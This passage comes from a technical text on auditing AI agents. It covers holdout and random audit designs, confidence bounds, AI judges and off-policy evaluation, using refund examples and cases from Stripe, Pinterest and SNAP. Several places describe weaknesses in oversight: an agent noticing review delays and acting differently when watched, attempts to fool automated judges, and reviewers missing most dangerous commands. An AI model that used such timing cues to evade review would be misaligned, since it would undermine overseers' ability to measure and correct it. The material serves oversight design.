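At a rate of 5%, holdout review prevents little harm. In the freed class it would stop about 3 of the 60 wrong refunds and save 135 dollars a month, but 147 customers with valid claims would have to wait. The case for holdout review is stronger when one error is very expensive, but 95% of the errors still get through. If an agent can delete a customer database, the company should review every deletion, because reviewing a sample would show how often wrong deletions happen without preventing most of them.

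Holdouts and audits also measure slightly different things. When a held refund arrives in the normal queue without its risk score, staff treat it like any other, so the rejections show what ordinary review would have stopped, which is the right figure for deciding whether to bring review back. An audit done once the outcome is clear gets closer to the true error rate. A shop could run a small holdout and a larger audit.

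Audits are also better than holdouts if the agent might behave differently when it expects a reviewer. When a refund that normally takes half a second takes an hour, the delay strongly suggests that a person is reviewing it. The software should therefore make the holdout draw only after the agent has committed to a proposal. The delay then can't change that proposal, though it could still affect the agent's next steps. The software can make the audit draw at the end of the day, when the agent can no longer change what it did.

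Holdout review has benefits besides measurement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving a share of decisions for people, because this keeps them engaged and skilled and produces training data. Cases that staff picked themselves might serve those purposes, but they wouldn't give an unbiased error rate.

A gate can also use the held cases to adjust its own threshold. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a system that attaches a confidence score to each decision. An expert reviews every decision with a score below a threshold τ before it takes effect, and spot-checks each of the others with a fixed probability γ. After decision t, the threshold moves:

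$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(1-\pi_t-\alpha)\,\frac{e_t H_t}{\pi_t}$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the decision was wrong, $H_t$ is 1 if the expert reviewed it, $\pi_t$ is its review probability, η is the step size, and α is the share of the system's errors that the operator allows to escape review. Only errors that the expert finds move the threshold. Suppose α is 10% and γ is 5%. An error below the threshold, where the expert reviews everything, lowers the threshold by 0.1η. An error found in a spot check raises it by 17η, because it represents about 20 errors, of which 19 escaped.

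Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. With η and γ both at 0.05, the difference is at most 4 percentage points when the expected number of errors is 1,000. The proof assumes that the expert is always right, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the scores or the stability of the system. Unlike KL-PBD, the cautious algorithm described earlier, this method never stops checking, so the gate would eventually react if a freed class became worse. In a test on 7,040 responses from language models, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On a smaller set of 1,361, which included deliberate attempts to fool automated judges, two of the three versions slightly exceeded the target.

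Whether the expansion can stand depends on the target. If 0.5% of the low-score refunds are wrong, the shop's agent makes 230 errors a month. After the expansion, about 86 of these (37%) escape review even with 5% spot checks, so a 10% target for that share would make the gate review more than it did before the expansion. Gibbs and colleagues also give a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. In the shop that share is 0.86%, so a 1% limit would leave the expansion in place.

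### Stripe: letting some blocked payments through

The payments company Stripe had the reverse of the shop's problem. Its model scored each card payment for fraud and blocked those with a score above 50. As Manapat explains in the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Stripe no longer learned which of the blocked payments were fraudulent, because a cardholder can't dispute a payment that never went through.

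A year after the first model, Stripe trained a new one with the same algorithm, the same features and the same amount of newer data. The new model was clearly worse, first in validation and then in production. Its training data came from a period when the first model was already blocking payments. Manapat wrote in the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title that a model trained on such data is biased towards the fraud its predecessor failed to stop. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat rejects this as the explanation for such a large drop.

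Stripe's solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments that it would have blocked, and see what happened. Manapat uses invented numbers to show how this reveals the model's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
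| Weight of each | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraud | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 cases of fraud, a recall of 0.89. Without the weights, recall would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 0.29, which would make a good model look bad. Stripe used the same weights in training, so each payment it had let through that the model would have blocked counted as 20 payments.

These labels are expensive, because in this example Stripe would let through 4,000 fraudulent payments. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through teaches the company little. Stripe therefore replaced the flat 5% with a sliding probability, which is highest just above 50 and falls to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 near 100. Each payment's weight then depends on its probability of getting through, so one that had a 20% chance counts as five.

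The sliding scale made Stripe's recall figure unstable. Stripe tracked recall over a rolling 90-day window, and the figure jumped when a single payment with a very high weight, such as 10,000, entered or left the window.

Manapat also warns that the units drawn must be independent. A fraudster whose card fails will try it again, so letting one attempt through changes whether later attempts happen. He solves this by making one draw for the whole checkout session and treating every attempt in it alike. A shop that uses holdout review has the same reason to draw by customer instead of by refund. With audits, drawing single refunds still gives an unbiased estimate because the actions have already run, but ten linked errors involving one fraudster give the shop less information than ten separate ones.

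Stripe had to accept some fraud to get its evidence, while a shop that samples approved refunds mostly needs extra staff time. The shop could also copy Stripe more directly by sending staff a random 5% of the refunds that its gate blocks for scoring above 0.9. It would then find out how many valid claims it was refusing, without paying any refund that staff thought was false.

### Pinterest: widening the region with audits in place

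*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an expansion at Pinterest that had random audits from the start. Simple models sort most new content, and a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, scores the doubtful remainder for low quality. Items below a threshold pass automatically, and the others go to human reviewers. Pinterest audits a sample of the automatic passes and logs each item's audit probability.

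The company ran the new model for three weeks alongside the old one before giving it control. The share of doubtful items that passed automatically then rose from 20.48% to 41.99%. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, and the normalised cost fell by 16.2%. All of this could have happened with a model that simply let more bad content through, so the important figure is the miss rate, the share of all low-quality items that pass automatically. If A is the set of automatic passes, O the set of items with a label, $q_i$ the probability that item i got its label, and $y_i$ is 1 for a low-quality item, then

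$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap O} y_i/q_i}{\sum_{i \in O} y_i/q_i}$$

Suppose reviewers find 400 low-quality items among those sent to them, where $q_i$ is 1, and 3 more in a 5% audit of the automatic passes. Each of the 3 has a weight of 20, so together they represent 60 missed items, and the estimated miss rate is 60/460, or 13%. Without the weights, it would be 3/403, or 0.7%.

Pinterest's estimated miss rate after the change was 13.18%, slightly lower than before. That estimate is much better evidence for an expansion than an approval rate, because it includes items that no reviewer would otherwise have seen. But Gao and colleagues don't report how many items Pinterest audited or how uncertain the estimate is, so the small improvement may be due to chance. They also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

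Gao and colleagues then tested several ways of retraining the model on its own records. They measured the share of low-quality items each version would miss if the lowest-scoring half of all items passed automatically. After retraining on a random, representative batch, the model missed 15.56%. After retraining on a batch chosen for the model's known errors, it missed 71.92%. Random scoring would miss about 50%, so the second model had learned to rank items partly backwards.

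They attribute the collapse to the distorted labels that selective review produces, but that may be only part of the explanation. A model's errors are good items with high scores and bad items with low scores, so training mostly on errors could teach a model to reverse its scores even if every item had a label. Either way, the errors a team happens to see are a poor training set.

Over six months of simulated monthly retraining, the average miss rate was 21.69% for a model that was never retrained and 17.73% for one retrained on random batches. A method that added uncertain and recent items, but kept each batch close to the natural mix, reduced it to 13.29%. These figures come from replaying old data, and Pinterest hasn't shown the same gains in live use.

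### What the log must contain

None of these calculations is possible later unless the software records the draw when it happens. Stripe logged each payment's score, the probability of letting it through, what the model would have done and what the system did. Pinterest also records the model version, the threshold and whether a label came from ordinary review or from an audit. An agent's log needs similar entries for every action, including those that the draw didn't pick:

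| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Review probability and result of the draw | The weights depend on them, and the audit rate may change from month to month |
| What the gate would have done without the draw | Otherwise a held refund looks like one that the gate found risky |
| Unit of the draw, such as a refund, customer or session | It shows which cases entered the sample together |
| Score, thresholds, and versions of the model, prompt and tools | An error rate applies only to the agent and gate that produced it |
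| Source of the label | Reviews that follow a complaint have no known probability |
| Verdict, outcome and their dates | Results arrive at different times |
| Status of every unfinished review, with a reason | Skipped reviews can bring the bias back |

Only labels from the random draw should count towards the estimated error rate, but it is easy to overlook where a label came from. Suppose a customer complains about a refund that the draw didn't pick, and staff discover that it was wrong. The shop should fix the error, but an analyst who gave it a weight of 20 would add 19 other errors to the estimate without evidence for them.

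The timing of audits matters because errors take longer to confirm than correct actions. An auditor can confirm a valid refund in two minutes, but may need three weeks to show that a claim was false. Partway through the audits, the finished ones will therefore contain too few errors. Stripe left about 60 days between the payments in its training data and the date of training, so that disputes had time to arrive. Ao and colleagues show that their method for choosing between systems stays valid when audits are late if it treats them as pending, and that this delays the decision by at most the longest audit delay.

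### When people skip the audits they were given

A random draw decides which cases a person should review, but if reviewers then choose which of those to finish, the labels are selective again. *SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky) studies models that request labels from experts who may refuse. An insurance investigator, for example, may decline a case because it is far away or doesn't look like fraud. If experts decline every kind of case equally often, the finished cases are a smaller but still random sample. Otherwise, a case's real probability of being labeled is its probability of being selected for review multiplied by the chance that the expert accepts it, and that chance is usually unknown.

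Sometimes the log is enough to correct for unfinished audits. If staff finish every lost-parcel refund audit but only half of the warranty refund audits, the shop can double the weight of the finished warranty audits. This works if staff skip warranty audits regardless of whether the refund was right, but it fails if they skip the messy claims, where the refund is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose staff leave 15 of the 150 audits in the freed class unfinished because the paperwork is confusing, and those 15 contain 2 of the 3 errors. The finished audits then show 1 error in 135, or 0.7%, although the rate across all 150 is 2%. Without assumptions about the missing 15, the shop can only say that the sample's error rate is between 0.7% and 10.7%. That range is ten percentage points wide because a tenth of the audits are missing.

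People may also have a motive to drop sampled cases that would reveal errors. The US food-benefit programme, SNAP, measures its error rate by having each state review a random sample of its own cases. The federal government rechecks some of them, and states with low error rates have received bonuses. According to the US Department of Justice (2021), Virginia admitted that its reviewers had been trained to find a way to call each decision correct. If they couldn't, they were told to "find a reason to 'drop' the case".

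Wisconsin used the same consultant. The US Department of Justice says the state improperly lowered its reported error rate, through practices that included trying to overturn errors or drop cases, and earned bonuses for three years as a result. The reported rate fell from 7.38% in fiscal 2008 to 1.1% in 2009, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it visited had used consultants or committees to reduce the errors that reviewers found, and concluded that the national error rate was understated. The agency in charge objected that other improvements might explain the falling rates, but the inspectors found no evidence that these had caused the sudden drops.

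Federal rules do penalise missing reviews. Under eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, a state that completes less than 98% of its required sample gets a higher official error rate:

$$r'' = r' + 2\,(1-C)\,S$$

Here r′ is the error rate before the adjustment, C is the share of the sample that the state completed, and S is the standard error, which measures sampling uncertainty. In the refund example, C is 0.9 and S is about 0.74 percentage points, so the rule would raise the shop's error rate only from 0.7% to 0.9%. That increase may discourage carelessness, but it is far too small to correct for reviewers who drop the cases with errors.

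A manager whose expansion depends on a low audit error rate has an incentive similar to the states', so someone else should decide whether an audit can be closed without a verdict. The shop can also have a supervisor investigate a random sample of the unfinished audits, for example 5 of the 15. Each of the 5 then represents 3 unfinished audits, and therefore 60 refunds. If the supervisor finishes all 5, the estimate is unbiased again, although imprecise with so few cases.

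## How many reviewed cases are enough?

If staff audit 150 refunds from the freed class and find no errors, they can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If 1% of the class's refunds were wrong, a random sample of 150 would contain no errors 22% of the time. If 6% were wrong, that would happen about once in 10,000 audits.

If errors are independent and auditors catch them all, the chance of n reviews without an error is $(1-e)^n$, where e is the true error rate. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate at which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the upper bound u:

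$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shortcut 3/n is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. At two minutes a review and 40 dollars an hour, the shop would pay this much for each claim:

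| Reviews without an error | Claim at 95% confidence | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 26% | 20 minutes | 13 dollars |
| 50 | below 6% | under 2 hours | 67 dollars |
| 150 | below 2% | 5 hours | 200 dollars |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | 100 hours | 4,000 dollars |
| 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 hours | 400,000 dollars |

The shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, so 300,000 reviews would mean reviewing every refund for 30 months. The round numbers are close to the exact ones. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same bound to false alarms from an AI-text detector, gives 2,995 as the number of clean reviews needed for "below 0.1%". The 95% is how often the bound would hold over many audits, not the probability that it holds for this particular class.

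*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals, and finds that an error rate of up to 25.9% remains possible. That figure covers only the error rate under review. If the count restarts after each rejection, it includes only cases that a person approved, so a long run could reflect a good reviewer or a careless one.

The bound also depends on how many of the errors the auditors catch. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harm. If the shop's auditors catch only half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles, and 150 clean reviews support only the claim that fewer than 4% of refunds are wrong.

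### When staff find a few errors

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software, uses the general form of the bound, named after Clopper and Pearson. If X is the number of errors in n reviews and staff found k, the upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance:

$$P(X \le k \mid n, u) = 0.05$$

| Errors found | Upper bound after 150 reviews | Reviews needed for "below 2%" |
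|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 149 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 236 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 313 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 386 |

Three errors in 150 is what the shop should expect at an error rate of 2%, but one such audit can't rule out 5%. The expansion loses money above about 3%. The manager had better evidence when making the decision, because the 3,000 verdicts from the last month of full review, 60 of them rejections, give an upper bound of 2.5%. (The cautious algorithm KL-PBD gave 3.7% for the same record, because its bound has to survive many repeated checks. The bounds here assume that the shop fixes the number of reviews in advance and looks once.)

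The shop needs many more reviews to show that the rate is below 3% when the true rate is close to 3%. If the true rate is 0.5%, about 160 reviews give the shop an 80% chance of showing this. If the true rate is 2%, the shop needs about 1,600 reviews for the same chance, which would take more than ten months at 150 audits a month.

### Noticing that the agent got worse

After an expansion, the shop mostly wants to know whether the error rate has risen. The power of a check is the chance that it raises the alarm when there is a real rise. Suppose the shop investigates whenever staff find seven or more errors in a month's 150 audits:

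| True error rate | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 3% |
| 3% | 17% |
| 4% | 39% |
| 6% | 80% |

A rise from 2% to 6% has a 4% chance of going unnoticed for two months, and false alarms come about once every two and a half years. That is good value for 200 dollars a month. A rise to 3% or 4% could easily go unnoticed for several months, though it also does less damage. With only 50 audits a month, an alarm set at four errors would detect the rise to 6% 35% of the time.

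### Spending a fixed budget better

A shop that can't review more cases can still choose which ones to review. Suppose again that the freed class consists of 2,700 lost-parcel refunds, 1% of them wrong, and 300 warranty refunds, 11% of them wrong. A plain random sample of 150 would include about 15 warranty refunds, and staff would find one or two errors among them.

The shop can instead split the class into strata, groups from which it draws separate random samples. For a given number of reviews, the estimated total is most precise if the reviews $n_h$ in stratum h follow this rule, where $N_h$ is the number of actions in the stratum and $e_h$ is its error rate:

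$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}$$

This gives about 110 reviews to lost parcels and 40 to warranty claims. Each review is weighted by the number of refunds it represents, about 25 for a lost parcel and 7.5 for a warranty claim.

| How the shop spends 150 reviews | Standard error of the estimate (true total: 60 errors) | Plain random reviews with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 34 | 150 |
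| 110 lost parcels, 40 warranty claims | 30 | about 200 |
| 30 lost parcels, 120 warranty claims | 50 | about 70 |

Reviewing mostly warranty claims would find the most errors, but it would give a worse estimate of the total number of errors than reviewing without targeting. Each of the 30 lost-parcel reviews would represent 90 refunds, so one error among them would add 90 to the estimate.

The rule also depends on error rates that the shop doesn't know. If last month's audit happened to find no errors among the lost parcels, the rule would assign them no reviews this month, and the shop would again have no new reviews to correct the estimate. Every stratum therefore needs a minimum number of reviews, whatever its record. Even a minimum of 20 a month adds up to 150 reviews in less than eight months.

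The rule of three also works for subgroups, but each subgroup needs its own sample. To claim "below 2%" for each of 20 product lines, the shop would need 150 clean reviews for each line, or 3,000 in total, which is as many as there are refunds in the whole freed class in a month. Even then, at 95% confidence, one of the 20 claims could easily be wrong.

Old reviews can reduce the bill, depending on how well they match the coming work. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose new audit cases to fill the gaps in an existing log. They minimise a measure of mismatch, which in the simplest case is

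$$\Psi = \sum_h \frac{(\text{share of } h \text{ in future work})^2}{\text{share of } h \text{ in the reviewed cases}}$$

Ψ is 1 when the reviewed cases match the future work perfectly, and when it is 2, they are worth roughly half their number. Suppose the shop has 1,000 old reviews, 90% of them lost parcels and the rest warranty claims, and expects warranty claims to make up half of next month's refunds. Then Ψ is 2.8, and the old reviews are worth about 360 reviews that match next month's mix. Adding 100 reviews in the old proportions raises that to about 400, whereas adding 100 warranty reviews raises it to about 650. Li and colleagues found that their full method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on two simulated control tasks and on driving logs, but they did not test it on language-model agents.

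### How tax authorities combine random and targeted audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to find people who underpay and estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of audit it uses to do this. Operational audits go mainly to returns with a high risk score. Research audits go to a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year and cover nearly every line.

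The IRS uses only its random research audits, not its operational audits, to estimate individual misreporting and to train its risk score. The model that selects suspicious returns is therefore trained on a sample it didn't select. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the sample has been shrinking. A shop that audits refunds after paying them doesn't burden honest customers, because they never notice the audit.

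Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population, and let each method choose 600 returns a year. Some of the results were:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimated average | Spread between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 12.7 million dollars | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
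| Highest predicted amounts only | 43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly targeted, estimate from the small random part | 41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Risk-weighted random draw | 40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most money. A model trained on those returns gave an estimate of the average for all taxpayers that was stable from run to run but wrong, which is dangerous because a stable number looks trustworthy. The small random part gave an estimate that is unbiased in theory (the 4.3% is due to chance) but varied a great deal.

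The risk-weighted draw groups returns by predicted risk, picks riskier groups more often, and draws at random within each. Weights then remove the resulting bias, as in the shop's audits. Each group has a minimum chance of being picked, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. This method found more than three times as much money as all-random audits, but its estimates had 1.7 times the spread.

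These results make a good case for a risk-weighted draw when an organisation wants to catch errors and measure them with the same staff. The organisation may still prefer two separate samples, which are easier to explain and harder to get wrong. Money from tax audits comes largely from big cases that a model can predict, whereas an agent's errors may be less predictable.

### Can an AI judge reduce the number of human reviews?

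An AI judge could look at all 3,000 refunds in the freed class for a few dollars, and a random human sample could correct its verdicts in the same way as the model's predictions earlier. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave this approach its name. If $f_i$ is 1 when the judge calls action i wrong and $Y_i$ is 1 when a person does, the estimate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

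The first sum covers all N actions and the second only the n that people reviewed.

Suppose the judge flags 107 of the 3,000 refunds, including 5 of the 150 that staff review. Staff find 3 errors in those 150, so the judge flagged 2 too many in the sample. This suggests it flagged about 40 too many in the whole class, so the estimate is 107 − 40 = 67 errors. Without the judge, the shop would have estimated 60.

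Using the judge could make the estimate less precise. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong refunds and flags 2% of right ones. The variance of $Y_i - f_i$ is then 0.0234, compared with 0.0196 for $Y_i$ alone, so the shop would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1. The best weight here is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 63 errors and a lower variance than human reviews alone.

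How many reviews does this save? Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and many unreviewed cases, the saving is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For a class with a 2% error rate and a judge that catches 80% of the errors, their formulas give:

| Right refunds that the judge flags | Human reviews saved |
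|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

False alarms matter a lot because there are 49 correct refunds for every wrong one. The judge that flags 2% of correct refunds agrees with people on almost 98% of cases, but it reduces the number of reviews by only about a third. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using at a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human labels and warns against running tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge and people agree closely. At an error rate of 2%, 15 labels would be far too few because they would usually contain no errors.

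*PPI++* states that its intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only with enough labels, because the shop has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.08 with 150. The paper also finds that using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the average tends to make the intervals too narrow. The shop's data are far from normal, and three errors are a poor basis for choosing a weight. It would be safer to choose the weight from older verdicts and keep it fixed.

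*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the human sample differently, to estimate the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. It then tests whether the agent's failure rate is below a threshold, with a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates. This method gives up some statistical power but shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, and it beats human review alone only if the judge is good enough. It suits common failures better than rare ones. With 150 human reviews, the estimate of a 2% false-alarm rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, more than half the error rate the shop wants to measure.

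*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, December 2025) reports the most encouraging figures. It compared five configurations of language models on 4,961 prompts. A cheap judge scored every response, and a model that cost 16 times as much supplied the reference scores. With reference scores for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of configurations correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with the expensive model. Across all sample sizes and shares of prompts with reference scores, it ranked 94% of the pairs correctly.

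The raw judge scores were much less reliable than their rankings suggested. Their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Even after calibration on normal answers, the judge overrated one configuration's deliberately unhelpful answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 fresh reference labels for each new configuration to detect such failures.

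The reference scores came from GPT-5, however, not people, so the study shows only that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one. Ranking average quality is also easier than measuring a 2% error rate. In a further test, the method became biased when the share of good cases in the calibration sample differed from the share in the data it was applied to. The human sample therefore has to come from the class that the claim is about. The shop would get this wrong if it calibrated a judge on the refunds that staff still review, of which 14% are wrong, and used it on the freed class.

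### When one fault causes many errors

All these numbers are calculated as if each refund were separate evidence, but an agent can make the same mistake hundreds of times, for example after a courier changes its date format. If the shop draws refunds at random from a month's records, its estimate for that month is still valid, but much less informative about the next month.

Suppose staff audit 150 refunds a month for a year and find no errors. If all 1,800 reviews were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.17%. But if errors come from faults that affect a whole month's refunds, the shop has only 12 independent observations, and the upper bound on the chance that a month has such a fault is 22%. Reviewing another thousand refunds from the same months would hardly change the 22% bound.

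Milder dependence has a milder effect. If the audited refunds come in groups of m, such as several from one customer, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n reviews are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 150 reviews give only as much information as 79 independent ones, so an audit that finds no errors supports an error rate below 3.7% instead of below 2%. The audit may not reveal this correlation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical limits on what an agent can do in repeated attempts, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test. The shop can at least spread its audits over days, customers and software versions. When it looks for causes, it can treat a cluster of identical errors as one fault, but it should still count every error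 in the rate.

### Weighting errors by what they cost

An error rate counts a wrong refund of 45 dollars the same as one of 1,500. If $L_i$ is the loss from a wrong action i, the shop can estimate the average loss per action instead:

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i\,Y_i\,L_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 freed refunds are for 1,500 dollars each. A 5% sample would include one or two of them, and if one was wrong, it would add 30,000 dollars to the estimated loss, because each sampled refund represents 20. Reviewing all 30 costs 40 dollars a month and removes this source of uncertainty. If staff review them before the money goes out, they also prevent the losses.

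Higher stakes also call for stronger evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Before accepting a clean result, this regulator needs at least 915 tests if the harm would occur at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The paper describes 915 tests as well within reach of current practice and 92,097 as out of reach.

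### Actions that should stay under approval

If a review costs c and would prevent an error that costs L, skipping the review saves money only when the error rate is below c/L. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3L/c clean reviews to show this, and those reviews cost c each:

$$\frac{3L}{c}\times c = 3L$$

So the evidence costs about three times as much as a single error. For refunds, that is 135 dollars for about 100 clean reviews. The shop can easily afford this, and if the expansion works, the shop will save thousands of dollars a month in staff time.

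Suppose the agent can also delete customer databases, which it does 20 times a month, and a wrong deletion costs a million dollars. Skipping review would save money only if fewer than about 1.3 deletions in a million were wrong. To show that the error rate is that low, the company would need 2.25 million clean reviews, which would cost 3 million dollars and take more than 9,000 years. Reviewing every deletion would cost 27 dollars a month, or 800 dollars if each review took an hour.

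Tests in a copy of the system could produce many more cases, but they would support the claim only if the test cases resembled the real ones and their failures were independent of one another. An AI judge can't supply the missing evidence either, because there would be too few real errors to measure how many it misses. The agent would also have changed many times before the evidence was complete.

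*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* takes a similar position from an engineering perspective. Under its approach, an agent gains authority one step at a time within a class of actions, evidence from one class doesn't count toward another, and some approval is always required.

The argument for keeping approval assumes that approval works. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, most of the million-dollar errors would still get through. With only 20 deletions a month, the company can add a second reviewer, a waiting period and regular seeded tests. It can also use backups to reduce the loss from a wrong deletion. If that loss falls to 500 dollars, about 1,100 clean reviews would be enough evidence to stop requiring approval. Collecting them would still take this company almost five years, but a company with 300 deletions a month would need only a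 few months.

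## Can past records show how a wider rule would perform?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from records made under an older one. For a gate, it requires the old rule, the new rule and a cost for each decision. In the shop, a review costs 1.33 dollars whether the refund is right or wrong, assuming that staff catch every error. A refund that runs unreviewed costs the shop nothing if it was owed and 45 dollars if it wasn't. Let $g_i$ be 1 if a rule runs refund i unreviewed and 0 if it sends the refund to staff, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the refund is wrong. The average cost of the rule is

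$$V(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,45\,g_i Y_i + 1.33\,(1-g_i)\,\bigr]$$

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) values decision rules in a similar way, with a separate payoff for each combination of decision and true outcome.

The manager's plan is easy to evaluate because staff reviewed every refund that it would exempt from review. Last month's 4,000 reviews cost 5,333 dollars. Under the new threshold, 1,000 reviews and 60 wrong refunds would have cost the shop 4,033 dollars, which is 1,300 dollars less. The 6,000 low-score refunds go through without review under both rules, so they don't affect the difference.

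The calculation gets harder when staff reviewed only some of the actions that the new rule would treat differently, or none of them.

### Three estimators on one log

Suppose the gate chose refunds for review at random for a month and logged the probabilities, much as Stripe did with blocked payments. The log contains 600 lost-parcel refunds, each with a 10% chance of review, and 400 warranty refunds, each with a 50% chance. Staff reviewed 66 of the lost-parcel refunds and found 1 wrong, and reviewed 212 of the warranty refunds and found 22 wrong. The task is to estimate how many errors a rule g would let through.

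The inverse-probability estimate counts each error found as 1/π errors, where $\pi_i$ is the review probability and $R_i$ is 1 if staff reviewed refund i:

$$\hat E_{\text{IP}} = \sum_i g_i\,\frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

If the rule frees both kinds of refund, this gives 1 × 10 + 22 × 2 = 54 errors. But the draw picked slightly more refunds than expected, and the weights of the reviewed refunds add up to 1,084 although there are only 1,000 refunds. The self-normalised estimate corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights, where $n_g$ is the number of refunds that the rule would run:

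$$\hat E_{\text{SN}} = n_g\,\frac{\sum_i g_i R_i Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i g_i R_i/\pi_i}$$

The result is 49.8 errors. The doubly robust estimate is the model-assisted estimate from the random audits, applied only to the refunds the rule would run.

Suppose the model predicts that 1% of lost-parcel refunds and 10% of warranty refunds are wrong, for a total of 46 errors. Staff found 0.34 more errors than predicted among the lost-parcel refunds they reviewed and 0.8 more among the warranty refunds. Weighting these differences by 10 and 2 adds 5 errors, which brings the estimate to 51.

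The same log can price several rules, including ones that were never in force:

| Rule | Inverse probability | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,333 dollars | 1,333 dollars | 1,333 dollars |
| Free lost parcels only | 983 dollars | 942 dollars | 956 dollars |
| Free both kinds | 2,430 dollars | 2,242 dollars | 2,295 dollars |

The plain inverse-probability estimate is right on average, but it can be erratic and can even give an error rate above 100%. The self-normalised estimate is usually steadier but has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. The doubly robust estimate is so named because, when an analyst has to estimate the review probabilities, it is approximately right in a large log if either those probabilities or the predictions are right.

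All three favour removing review only for lost parcels, but they all rely on 66 reviews that found only one error. The true error rate could be as high as 7%, well above the 3% at which skipping review stops being worthwhile. A better estimator wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much.

### A new gate, new work or a new agent

If only the gate changes, the agent still makes the same proposals, so the old verdicts describe the actions that the new gate would run. If the agent also gets different work, the verdicts need a second weight. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give a formula for this case, in which each labelled case counts

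$$\frac{\text{share of such cases in the new work}}{\text{share of such cases in the old work}} \times \frac{1}{\pi}$$

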